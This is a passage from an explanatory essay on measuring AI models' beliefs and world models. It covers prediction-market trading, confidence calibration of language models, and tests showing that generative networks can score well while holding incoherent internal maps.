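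Profits are an imperfect guide to beliefs for the same reason. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept an agent's forecasts fixed and changed only how it chose and sized its bets. This alone improved its results materially, though the sample was modest. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) explains that a trader who holds a bet until the event is settled has to be closer to the truth than the market to profit, while one who sells earlier only has to predict the next price. An agent can therefore profit from trading without having accurate beliefs about the event.

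Researchers can measure accuracy more directly by comparing stated confidence with results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) did this with 300 questions from a prediction market. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 answered similar shares correctly (69% and 65%), but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12 percentage points for Claude and almost 40 for GPT-5.2. Of the five models tested, only Claude gave probabilities that were better than uninformed guessing.

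### Good performance with an incoherent map

A network can also perform well without a coherent model of its environment. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied networks that generate sequences of moves in games, logic puzzles and navigation. Each environment has finitely many states, and the current state and the move together determine the next state.

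Their tests draw on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that two sequences of moves can count as leading to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. A network with a coherent map should therefore allow the same onward journeys after any two routes to the same street corner, and should distinguish routes to corners with different onward journeys. The networks did well on existing tests of world models, but the new tests showed that their maps were much less coherent than they had seemed. Such a network could fail when used for a slightly different task.

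A high score for legal moves is almost no evidence that a network has a map. Suppose drivers may turn right at 95 of a city's 100 corners. A network that always turns right will make a legal move at 95% of them without any information about where it is.

This doesn't conflict with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which doesn't cover myopic tasks such as choosing a legal next move. The theorem requires an agent to be competent at goals that, in a city, would include reaching distant corners by unusual routes. A network with an incoherent map would fail at some of these goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If the theorem is right, one would expect the failures on slightly different tasks.

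Nayebi's result about memory fits these experiments more closely, because the networks have to work out their current state from past moves. But an agent that confuses two histories can still score very well on average if the test rarely includes goals that require opposite choices after those histories. Whether a high score implies a good map therefore depends on which goals the test includes.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* searches for difficult cases by testing networks on adversarial sequences, which are chosen to expose errors. This comes closer to what the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires than averaging over typical sequences does. The paper also warns that reading a network's internal states can wrongly suggest that its world model is sound.
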